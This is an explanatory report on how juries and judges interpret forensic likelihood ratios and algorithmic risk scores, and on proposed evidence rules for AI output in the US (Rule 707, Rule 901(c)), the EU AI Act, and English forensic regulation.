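Likelihood ratios can reflect the condition of a particular sample, but jurors have to understand them. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, review 17 papers on how well lay people do so. They compare the ratio an expert presents with the *effective* likelihood ratio, which shows how much a participant's opinion actually changed:

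effective LR = odds after hearing the evidence / odds before hearing it

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 0.25) that the defendant left a trace. An expert reports a likelihood ratio of 100, and the juror's estimate rises to 60 per cent (odds of 1.5). The effective ratio is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6, so the juror has greatly undervalued the evidence. Using the reported ratio correctly would have raised the estimate to 96 per cent.

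A small ratio can cause a more serious misunderstanding, which psychologists call the *weak evidence effect*. Suppose the expert reports a ratio of 5, which many laboratories would describe as "weak support". This should raise the juror's estimate from 20 to 56 per cent, but the juror thinks that an expert with so little to offer must have a poor case, and lowers it to 15 per cent. The effective ratio is then about 0.7, so the juror has counted evidence against the defendant in the defendant's favour.

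Some tools respond to poor conditions by giving weaker results. A voice-comparison system does this when an analyst calibrates it on noisy recordings. The approach works only if jurors treat a weak result, such as a likelihood ratio of 5, as slightly helpful to the prosecution, not as a sign that the tests went badly.

Replacing numbers with words can also hide how much the evidence has weakened. On one scale that Morrison and colleagues quote, a ratio from 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong support" and one from 10 to 100 is "moderate support". In the earlier example of a face match, blur reduced the ratio from 900 to 12. On this scale, the jury would hear "moderate" instead of "moderately strong", even though the evidence had become 75 times weaker.

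An earlier review, which Morrison and colleagues quote, found that people vary widely in how they interpret such phrases but tend to rank them in roughly the right order. It also concluded that jurors do not understand numerical testimony well, though they may prefer to hear it. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes mock-jury research by the psychologist Kristy Martire in which small changes in wording greatly changed people's reactions.

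Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, compared likelihood ratios with verbal equivalents and with the chance that a random person would match. *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* (2022) compared them with information about experts' performance and error rates. Yet Morrison and colleagues conclude that the existing research does not show which format people understand best. They still want experts to use likelihood ratios because they consider the alternatives illogical. That is a sound reason for experts to calculate likelihood ratios, but jurors also have to be able to use them.

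Judges make these mistakes too. The review cites many rulings that misunderstand likelihood ratios, including *R v T* (2010), a notorious decision by the Court of Appeal for England and Wales.

### Serving judges who receive risk scores

Online volunteers do not have to answer for their decisions, so studies of judges in real cases are also useful. The best evidence concerns risk scores rather than warnings. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research, including the first randomised field trial, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges received a score and recommendation from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not in others.

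Judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but that figure overstates the tool's influence, since they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. They made about as many mistakes about who would reoffend as they did without the tool. The trial covered 1,891 cases. If half of them had a score, the trial could reliably have detected a change of about six percentage points in an outcome that occurs 30 per cent of the time, but it might have missed a smaller change.

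The influence of risk scores on judges is clearer in Virginia, where courts began using them in the early 2000s to sentence people for non-violent felonies and sex offences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just above and just below a cutoff. The two groups pose almost the same risk, but for non-violent offenders the tool recommended an alternative to prison only below the cutoff. Non-violent offenders just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

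The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they relied on the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual rise was 4 points.

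Courts have long regarded young people as less to blame for their crimes, and a score that predicts reoffending does not measure blame. Judges who disregard the score for that reason are acting much as the fifth Wisconsin caution suggests, so their decisions should not be counted as failures to use the tool.

Recommendations can change decisions even when they add no information about risk. Judges in Kentucky already had predictions about defendants when the state added explicit recommendations on bail, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains. Albright (2025) compared cases in which judges received these recommendations with cases in which they did not. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the protection from blame that a recommendation gives judges if the defendant goes on to commit a crime.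 Judges in Virginia likewise told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have.

A general caution does not change those incentives, and decision-makers have to attend to it along with everything else in the file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule using only two factors best predicted the choices of about three-quarters of the participants, though judges say they weigh many more. If judges consider so little of what is in front of them, they are unlikely to consider five standing cautions.

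The Harvard Law Review comment raised the concern that judges would find it hard to defy an algorithm, but later evidence mostly suggests otherwise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides and no sign that judges treat the tools as a shortcut. It matters more whether judges override the tools in the right cases, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed aggravating circumstances that it did not take into account. Others did worse and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

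Judges who are free to disregard a score can also favour some defendants over others. In the Virginia courts where the tool had most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more often lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores. A general caution gives judges a reason to discount any score and leaves them to decide which defendants' scores to discount.

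### Comparing the forms of warning

The table groups the experiments described here by the kind of warning and by who received it. A dash means that none of them tested that combination.

| What the decision-maker receives | Volunteers and former jurors | Serving judges |
|---|---|---|
| General caution | Estimates changed, bail decisions did not | – |
| Error rate | Fewer guilty votes for a declared fingerprint match | – |
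| Flag on one particular result | – | – |
| No result | Better decisions when software withheld advice people did not need | About as many errors without a risk score as with one |

The third row shows the most important gap, and a fairly simple experiment could fill it. Researchers could give judges a set of cases with known outcomes, some of them outside the tool's validated range. One group would receive a general caution with every result, a second would receive flags on the out-of-range results, and a third would receive no result for those cases. The experiment should measure whether judges rely less on bad results and just as much on good ones, since an overall drop in trust would look like success even if judges were rejecting good results.

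The evidence on withholding results is only indirect. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed software that advises people only when the advice is likely to help them. In a large experiment, it led to better decisions than software that always gave advice. But it withheld advice that people were unlikely to need, whereas a program that withholds a result because the input is out of range leaves people without help on what may be the hardest cases.

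The effect of withholding a result on the defendant depends on the decision. If a jury gets no DNA result, the prosecution has less evidence, which helps the defendant. But a defendant whose risk score would have led to a recommendation of release may be worse off without it, because the bail judge can't cite the recommendation to justify releasing them. Flagging the score could have the same effect, since a judge who relied on a flagged score to release someone would find the decision harder to defend later.

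Examiners are better able to act on a warning than judges or jurors, because they can go back to the sample. A face examiner who sees a flag for blur can look for a sharper frame, and a DNA analyst can check the peaks again. But when the software cannot support a result, examiners cannot safely rely on their own judgment instead. In a study cited by Morrison and colleagues, handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features of writing were, and were off by an average of 20 percentage points. A laboratory that lets examiners overrule a flag should therefore test how often they are right when they do.

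Until someone tests flags properly, withholding the result is safer when a tool is clearly outside its validated range and a mistake could help convict someone, because jurors then have no number to misread. Withholding results for borderline inputs would waste too much evidence. For those inputs, a flag with a reason and a weaker likelihood ratio seems better, even though jurors may misinterpret it.

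### When warnings make people reject sound evidence

Warnings can also make people trust good evidence too little. The graphical warnings in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment made people reject good advice, and the reviews of forensic testimony report that jurors already often undervalue evidence. According to Garrett and colleagues, jurors may distrust a new method even if it is more reliable than an old one. A stern warning about AI could therefore lead them to prefer a confident eyewitness to a well-tested program.

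The Harvard Law Review comment acknowledges that judges might discount risk scores too much and fail to recognise low-risk offenders. In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert find that COMPAS predictions favour jailing people over releasing them. If so, judges should be more sceptical of high scores than of low ones, but the Wisconsin cautions do not distinguish between them. The paper also shows that a correction can remove most of this bias and make the predictions more accurate overall. If a fault is consistent enough to correct, correcting it is better than warning judges about it.

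Flags can also be wrong. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 inputs were out of range, and the detector flagged 58 results, 50 of them false alarms. At the error rates in that example, about 3 of the 58 flagged results would be wrong, so jurors who ignored all 58 would avoid about 3 mistakes but lose about 55 correct results.

Jurors should not ignore the flags. A flagged result would be nearly three times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one (about 6 per cent compared with 2 per cent). Jurors would need to hear both figures to weigh a flagged result properly.

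## United States evidence rules and the proposed Rule 707

Judges can exclude a doubtful result so that jurors don't have to discount it. In federal courts, Rule 702 allows this when an expert relies on software, and the judge in *United States v. Ortiz* used it to exclude the prosecution's DNA result. But Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, and a party can offer a machine's output without one.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a face match presented by a witness who only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. That witness is not an expert, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. A party may not need the witness at all, because Rule 902(13) accepts a written certificate that a computer record is authentic.

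That leaves Rule 901, on authenticity. A party can authenticate a machine's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result", and the judge only has to decide whether a reasonable juror could believe that. Under Rule 702, by contrast, the judge must find it more likely than not that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably. Suppose an officer testifies that the program has always worked well for the department. A juror could believe this, so it might satisfy Rule 901, even if the officer never learned how many of the matches were wrong.

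In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt University law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

### An AI-enhanced video in Washington State

Existing law can work well when a party does call an expert. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), Joshua Puloka claimed self-defence at his trial for killing three people in a shooting outside a bar near Seattle. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a blurry phone video that a videographer had sharpened with AI software from Topaz Labs.

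The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the phone's original recording, so the software had estimated roughly fifteen in every sixteen. The videographer did not know what footage the developers had used to train the software.

Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington uses the *Frye* test, and he found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept this use of AI. He also feared that the video would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within a trial about how the software worked. Under *Frye*, he could exclude the video without a validation study, which the court would have needed to find out how often such software invents details in blurry footage.

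The ruling came about because the defence offered its videographer as an expert and prosecutors had their own forensic video analyst who could explain the problem. Other cases may lack one or both. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that the few reported decisions on AI evidence show uncertainty about how the traditional rules apply.

### The version published in 2025

The committee considered adding a passage on machines to Rule 702. It decided against this because it had amended the rule only in 2023, and because a passage about one kind of evidence would fit badly in a rule that covers every kind of expert. It drafted a separate Rule 707 instead and released it for public comment in August 2025.

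That version applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would have been expert testimony coming from a person. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met the four conditions of Rule 702. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

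The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many critics thought the proposed rule covered too much. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". The rule exempted simple scientific instruments, but critics found that phrase vague. An earlier version, quoted by Law360, used "basic" instead of "simple". Neither word settles whether the exemption covers a breath tester such as the Alcotest. *Texas Law Review*'s article *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites a committee memo that lists electric scales and blood-pressure machines as examples of exempt machines, but an Alcotest does much more than either.

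Others feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to call one. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, since a rule that adds conditions cannot make such evidence easier to admit. But the rule might give the idea to lawyers who had never thought of offering AI output without an expert, so the critics had reason to want the rule to require one.

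### The redraft of May 2026

The committee revised the rule at its meeting in May 2026. The main changes were:

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | Product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |
| Reliability | Refers to the four conditions of Rule 702 | Writes out the same four conditions |
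| Expert | Not mandatory | Normally needed to establish reliability |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the accompanying note | A condition of admission |

The new exemption relies on *judicial notice*, in which a judge accepts a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute. Courts already accept Google Maps distances this way.

The definition of AI comes from a 2020 federal law and covers a machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Face recognition and AI-enhanced video probably qualify. A breath tester that decides whether to accept a breath might also qualify if the definition is read literally, even though it runs a fixed program. The accompanying note refers judges to the 2020 law for a fuller description, in which AI systems build models from what they perceive and draw inferences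 from those models. This should help exclude simple devices, but lawyers could still argue about intermediate cases.

The rule would cover only some functions of certain tools. Cellebrite, for example, makes software that copies the contents of a phone. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that a plain copy may need no expert. But if investigators use an AI tool to infer the owner's key contacts from that copy, she thinks courts should test the tool's conclusions as they would an analyst's.

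### What a party would have to prove about the input

The fourth condition of the redraft, like part (d) of Rule 702, requires that the method be applied reliably to the facts of the case. Under the draft note, judges assessing this for AI should consider whether anyone has validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and whether its training data are "sufficiently representative to render an accurate output for the population involved".

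Suppose prosecutors want an officer to tell the jury that a program matched the defendant to a security photograph. The face in the photograph has 30 pixels between the eyes, and the developer's tests used faces with at least 64. Under the redraft, prosecutors would have to give the defence notice and would normally need an expert. They would also have to persuade the judge that the program probably works at 30 pixels. If nobody has tested it at that resolution and nobody can justify extrapolating from the other tests, the judge should exclude the match. Under Rule 901, the same lack of evidence might not be a reason to exclude it.

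The passages on validation and training data can lead to different conclusions. A program may have been trained on few young Asian faces but have a well-measured error rate for that group. Its output is better evidence about a young Asian defendant than that of a program trained on many such faces but never tested on them, because the court can learn how often the first program is wrong. If that error rate is low, the limited training data should not matter much.

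Two other passages in the note do not repeat the condition about similar circumstances. The first allows a party without an expert, in exceptional circumstances, to rely on "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". Under the second, judges should usually exclude a program's result if nobody can explain how the program reached it, but an expert can overcome that problem by explaining how developers trained the program and showing that it has a low error rate. A program tested only on sharp photographs may well have a low error rate, and a judge who read only these passages could wrongly think that was enough for a blurred photograph. Adding "on inputs like the one in this case" to both passages would fix this.

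The redraft does not require a program to recognise or flag an out-of-range input. The rule applies to the party offering the evidence, which has to make its case to the judge with whatever records the program leaves. This gives developers a mixed incentive. A program that logs the quality of each photograph and refuses unsuitable ones would make it easier to show that an input was in range. But a flag gives the other side an argument for exclusion, so a prosecutor might prefer a program that never raises one. Judges should therefore not treat the absence of a flag as a sign that the input was in range unless the program can raise flags and someone has tested how many out-of-range inputs it misses.

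The note would help somewhat by having judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output. They would also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the other side has enough information about how it works. An opponent could use these points to request a program's warning log. An explicit duty to disclose any warning about the particular result would be simpler and harder to evade.

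The redraft would also have little effect on many of the decisions in which software matters most, because the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or passes sentence. Even a federal judge could sign a warrant like the one for Robert Dillon, or consider a risk score like Eric Loomis's, without applying Rule 707. State courts have their own rules, though many follow the federal ones. According to Bellin, the states have not agreed on a solution either.

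### Whether to insist on an expert

Committee members considered three versions of the redraft. One always required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. Another, which they preferred, normally required this but allowed other proof in exceptional circumstances. The strictest also required an expert to testify at trial, so that the other side could cross-examine someone.

Supporters of a strict requirement have a good argument about the validated range. Someone has to explain how the validation study applies to the photograph or recording in the case, and that person should be available to answer questions about blur, angle or noise, because a published error rate isn't enough to answer them.

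Some commenters objected that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability without an expert. A strict expert requirement would also be expensive for people with little money, including defendants who want to use AI evidence themselves. Roth suggested allowing late notice for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary. She also read the preferred version as letting a party submit the expert's conclusions in a sworn statement, which would cost less than bringing the expert to court.

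Under the preferred version, once the judge has admitted the output, the party can present it to the jury without the expert. The draft note acknowledges that the other side then has nobody to cross-examine about the system. The other side can still bring its own expert, reports or data, or show that the program has produced inconsistent outputs. The note suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable.

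That instruction is a general caution and has the same weakness as those in Wisconsin. An instruction that the developer never tested the program on faces this small would help jurors more. But if the judge knows this, it may be better to exclude the result.

### What a self-validating program would have to show

A few commenters expected AI to become "self-validating", which would make a strict expert requirement outdated. A court would still need separate evidence that a program's assurances about its results are reliable, because those assurances are outputs of the same program. The idea is appealing because a program that reliably detected its own limits could give every court the same check at almost no cost.

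One way to measure this is with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the program certifies results that it considers in range:

LR = P(certified | input in range) / P(certified | input out of range)

Suppose 90 per cent of the inputs a court sees are in range, and the program certifies 95 per cent of those. If it also certifies 20 per cent of out-of-range inputs, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and a certified input has about a 98 per cent chance of being in range. If it certifies 65 per cent of out-of-range inputs, the ratio is only about 1.5. The certificate looks just as reassuring, but it raises the chance that an input is in range only from 90 to about 93 per cent. The best of 21 detectors had a 65 per cent miss rate on the hardest set of unfamiliar photographs described earlier.

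A developer would therefore have to test the program on inputs deliberately chosen to be out of range. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the program wrongly certifies no more than 5 per cent of such inputs, the developer would need to test at least 59, and with only 59 the program would have to reject them all. That result would cover only the kind of input tested, so 59 blurred photographs would not show how the program handles faces turned away from the camera. The developer would also have to show that the certified results are accurate, because a program can correctly reject inputs outside its range and still be wrong too often on those within it.

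Someone other than the developer should run, or at least repeat, these tests on the version used in the case, because an update could change how well the program detects unfit output without making it worse at its main job. The court would also need to know how often the program refuses to certify, or a party could submit different copies of a photograph until one passed.

Breath-testing machines come closest to validating themselves, but they cannot detect an error in their reference solution, which is why the skipped thermometer checks in New Jersey mattered. A face-recognition program has no reference photograph that it can measure alongside each new one and so check whether it still works under the same conditions. Self-validation could reduce how often courts need an expert, but someone would first have to test the self-check, and for now a judge would need an expert to explain that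 test.

### The argument that no new rule is needed

The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, argued that trial judges can already require experts and other information under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She said the department had not seen parties offer AI evidence without experts and regarded this as a possible future problem. She also worried that the rule would cover established technologies that combine AI with other methods, and that judges would disagree about which of these qualified for judicial notice.

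The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagree. They told the committee that parties are already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens said that federal defenders were seeing it too. Prosecutors and defence lawyers both have an interest in the answer, since the new conditions would often apply to prosecutors' evidence and benefit defendants.

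The small number of reported decisions is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because defence lawyers cannot object to AI output they do not know about. Even if the department is right that the problem is rare, a rule that rarely applies should cause little trouble. The department's objection to the definition is stronger, because parties could spend time and money arguing over whether a familiar program counts as AI.

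The department's reliance on Rule 611 is less convincing. A careful judge could use that rule to demand validation on inputs like the one in the case, but the rule doesn't require judges to do so before admitting the output. Rule 707 would require them to decide whether the output was reliable.

Some people who want regulation would prefer standards other than Rule 702's. In testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January hearing, a witness complained that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to apply it to algorithms, and urged the committee to write standards for machines. Such standards could mention the validated range directly. The committee objects that an expert who relied on AI would then face two sets of standards, one for the testimony and another for the program. The committee could avoid this duplication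 by keeping the shared conditions and making the note's passages on validation more specific.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

Bellin thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate, since experts must already show that the AI tools they use are reliable. In a forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article, he proposes filling the remaining gap with hearsay law. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies, because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it.

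The present rules define hearsay as a statement by a person, so courts would need a new rule or a new interpretation to treat AI output as hearsay. An officer who repeated ChatGPT's conclusion would then be in much the same position as one who repeated what an absent bystander had said. The committee thinks hearsay law probably does not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But that could also be a reason to exclude the evidence.

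Judges already know the hearsay rule and could use it to exclude the ChatGPT testimony without studying how ChatGPT works. The rule would do less to identify out-of-range inputs, because it is mainly about whether the source of a statement can be questioned in court, and a program can be wrong about a blurred photograph whoever presents the result. It would help indirectly if it made parties call an expert, whose testimony Rule 702 would then cover. Much would depend on the exceptions to the hearsay rule, since a crime laboratory might argue that its routine software results are business records.

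### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that both sides agree came from AI. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers recordings and documents that one side presents as genuine and the other says are fake. Under the current rules, a witness who recognises the people in a video can provide enough evidence of authenticity for the jury to see it, even if the other side has credible evidence that the video is a deepfake.

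Under the draft, the party calling an item fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. If it does, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. An unsupported claim that an item is a deepfake would not meet the first requirement, which should discourage lawyers from routinely challenging genuine recordings.

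Shapiro asked how anyone could complete the first step if good deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, answered that there can be other signs, such as which device the file came from. An inconclusive result from a detector should not normally count towards the first step, but a positive result might. Judges are generally not bound by the evidence rules when they decide whether to admit something, so they could probably consider a detector's result at this stage even if it would fail Rule 707 at trial. They would then have to check for themselves whether anyone had tested the detector on compressed copies.

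Most judges surveyed already favour something like the first step. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges in the survey had faced a deepfake challenge, and 82 per cent of the others said they would want some initial evidence before looking into one. A narrow majority of that same group also wanted the rules amended. Only 45 per cent of the judges contacted replied, so judges as a whole may be less keen on an amendment.

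### Where the drafts stand

In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on Rule 707 for now. Members agreed that the changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, but first wanted to hear from AI experts and practising lawyers. They agreed unanimously to continue with the preferred version in the autumn. They also held back Rule 901(c). They had considered keeping a finished draft of that rule ready in case deepfakes became common in court.

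The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to a notice reposted by Govly (2026). It planned to hear a panel on the technology and a panel of criminal and civil litigators, then discuss both drafts. Before the meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the committee, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, to consider whether either rule was necessary and whether litigants and companies could work with them as the technology changed.

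Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the project has since become bogged down in concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and how to define AI. It says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, which falls short of a decision to abandon it. The committee's May papers show members still planning to refine both drafts, but they predate the October meeting and so cannot confirm or refute the report. Bellin writes that the proposed federal rule "did not survive" public comment, which is true of the 2025 wording, though the committee kept the main idea in its redraft.

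Even if the committee revives the project, neither rule could take effect before December 2029 on the timetable Furman gave members in May. He said a rule published for comment in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, and the committee missed that publication date and accepted another year's delay. Until a rule takes effect, a defendant who faces AI output offered without an expert will have to find out that it came from AI and then persuade the judge to use existing powers.

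## Duties on developers and laboratories in Europe and Britain

Rule 702 and draft Rule 707 matter only once one side offers a result in court. By then the police may have arrested someone because of that result, which came from a program they bought years earlier. The European Union has passed a law that puts duties on developers before they sell a tool and on police before they use it. England and Wales regulates forensic laboratories, but its courts presume that computers work correctly.

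### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its demanding requirements only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by purpose. The Act covers a tool only if it counts as AI, which should exclude a breath tester that runs a fixed series of checks.

| Use | Entry in Annex III | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Police search a database for a face | Remote biometric identification | Yes |
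| Police check whether a video is fake | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Probably |
| Police run DNA mixture software | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Unclear |
| A judge checks whether a video is fake | Helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts | Probably |
| A university checks students' work | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | In exams, but perhaps not for essays written at home |
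| A defence expert checks a video | None | No |

The entry on evaluating evidence covers tools used by or for law enforcement authorities to investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission's 2021 draft also had a separate entry for police deepfake detectors, which legislators deleted. These detectors still seem to be covered, since deciding whether a video is genuine is surely evaluating its reliability, although a developer could argue that the deletion exempts them. DNA software is harder to classify because it calculates how strongly a sample supports a proposition but does not assess the sample itself.

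Article 6 exempts some listed tools that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. A face search poses a significant risk even when it produces only a lead, as Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail after such a search.

### Instructions, oversight and accuracy

Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance on particular groups of people and specify what the input should be like. This comes close to making developers publish a validated range, but a developer that never tested different camera angles could warn only that accuracy may fall for faces turned to one side, which gives the police no limit to apply.

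Under Article 14, the people overseeing a tool must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies and disregard its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The experiment with the Wisconsin warnings suggests that this kind of general caution will change few decisions.

Article 14 is stricter for face searches, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate. The second check should catch some careless mistakes, but it will catch fewer of those caused by a poor image because both people are looking at the same image.

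Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. It sets no maximum error rate. One of the Act's recitals suggests, as one option, mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries, which is a form of abstention. Recitals explain the law but do not themselves impose duties.

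None of the three articles expressly requires a flag on an individual result. The best argument for one is that Article 13 also requires that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. An officer cannot properly interpret a score of 0.92 without knowing that the photograph was too blurred for the tested error rate to apply. But a developer could reply that the manual explains this, and Article 13 does require most of the information to appear in the instructions.

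Article 26 requires police to follow the manual and to ensure that the input, where they control it, is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. A search using a face with 30 pixels between the eyes therefore breaks the law if the manual requires 64, but police can argue that their image was good enough if the manual only specifies "good-quality images". Article 12 requires face-search systems to log the image that led to each match, so that an investigator can measure it later.

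### A start date of December 2027

These duties do not apply yet. For stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the change, with 174 abstentions, and explains that the extra time is for standards and support measures. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the final law as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect three days later and that the postponement covers law enforcement systems.

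### The Forensic Science Regulator's code

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator sets standards for forensic work in criminal cases. The office dates from 2007, but its code became legally enforceable only in October 2023. A second version took effect in October 2025.

The code makes the laboratory responsible for showing that a method suits its intended use. The laboratory sets out what investigators and courts need from the method, turns those needs into measurable criteria, tests the method against them and records its limits. It can rely on another organisation's validation, but must check that the method works with its own staff and equipment.

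Practitioners must also declare in their reports whether they complied with the code. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* requires those who did not comply to attach an annex on what they did to reduce the risks. It provides separate wording for new or rarely used methods that the laboratory's accreditation does not cover.

A declaration is closer to a flag than anything in the AI Act is, because it reaches the court along with the result. But it mostly concerns the method. If a laboratory has validated its software for five-person mixtures and an analyst mistakes a six-person mixture for a five-person one, the analyst will declare compliance in good faith.

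It can also be hard to tell which result a declaration of non-compliance concerns. The Forensic Capability Network's *Declaration Guidance Version 3* (2026), which advises police forensic units, says that one declaration gives the combined status of all the work in a report. If nine tests complied and one did not, the reader has to check the annex to identify the non-compliant test.

A breach of the code does not automatically exclude the evidence, but courts may take it into account. In *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code*, the Crown Prosecution Service expects that in many cases a breach will affect the evidence's weight rather than its admissibility. Defence lawyers then have to explain to jurors why the breach matters. The Forensic Capability Network's *Guidance for Forensic Practitioners Attending Court* warns practitioners to expect questions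 about any safeguards they have said were missing, especially if their evidence is critical to the case.

The Regulator can also act before a trial. The draft second version of the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* describes powers to investigate and to require compliance when someone's forensic work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or to the course of justice. "Substantial" means only that the risk is more than theoretical. Declarations appear in separate case reports, so they alone do not show how many laboratories comply.

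The code applies only to the forensic activities it specifies, whether or not they involve AI. It therefore does not cover a university's essay detector or a deepfake detector in a family court. A risk score used in sentencing is not forensic science in the ordinary sense. A face search may give a detective a name without ever leading to an expert report, which is where a declaration would go.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedural rules for criminal courts, has considered making such gaps more visible. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), members agreed that it would help if experts had to state in their reports which regulation applies to them, or that none does. They postponed a final decision until the family courts' rule committee had decided on a similar proposal.

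### The presumption that computers work

From the mid-1980s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone offering a computer-produced document as evidence in a criminal case to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer, and that no malfunction had affected it. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. It thought a presumption that computers were working properly would work fairly.

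Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If the opposing party produces evidence that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the output must then prove that it was working, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, when its Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls. Faults in Horizon had created some of those shortfalls. But a sub-postmaster who blamed the computer had to find signs of a fault in a system controlled by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that sub-postmasters lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to do this. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them, and Parliament quashed many of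 the convictions with a special law in 2024.

The old rule, section 69, might not have saved every sub-postmaster. At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who was jailed, a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. Under section 69, the Post Office could have called a similar witness to say that Horizon was working. But it would have had to prove this from the start, which would have given defence lawyers a reason to ask for the fault records.

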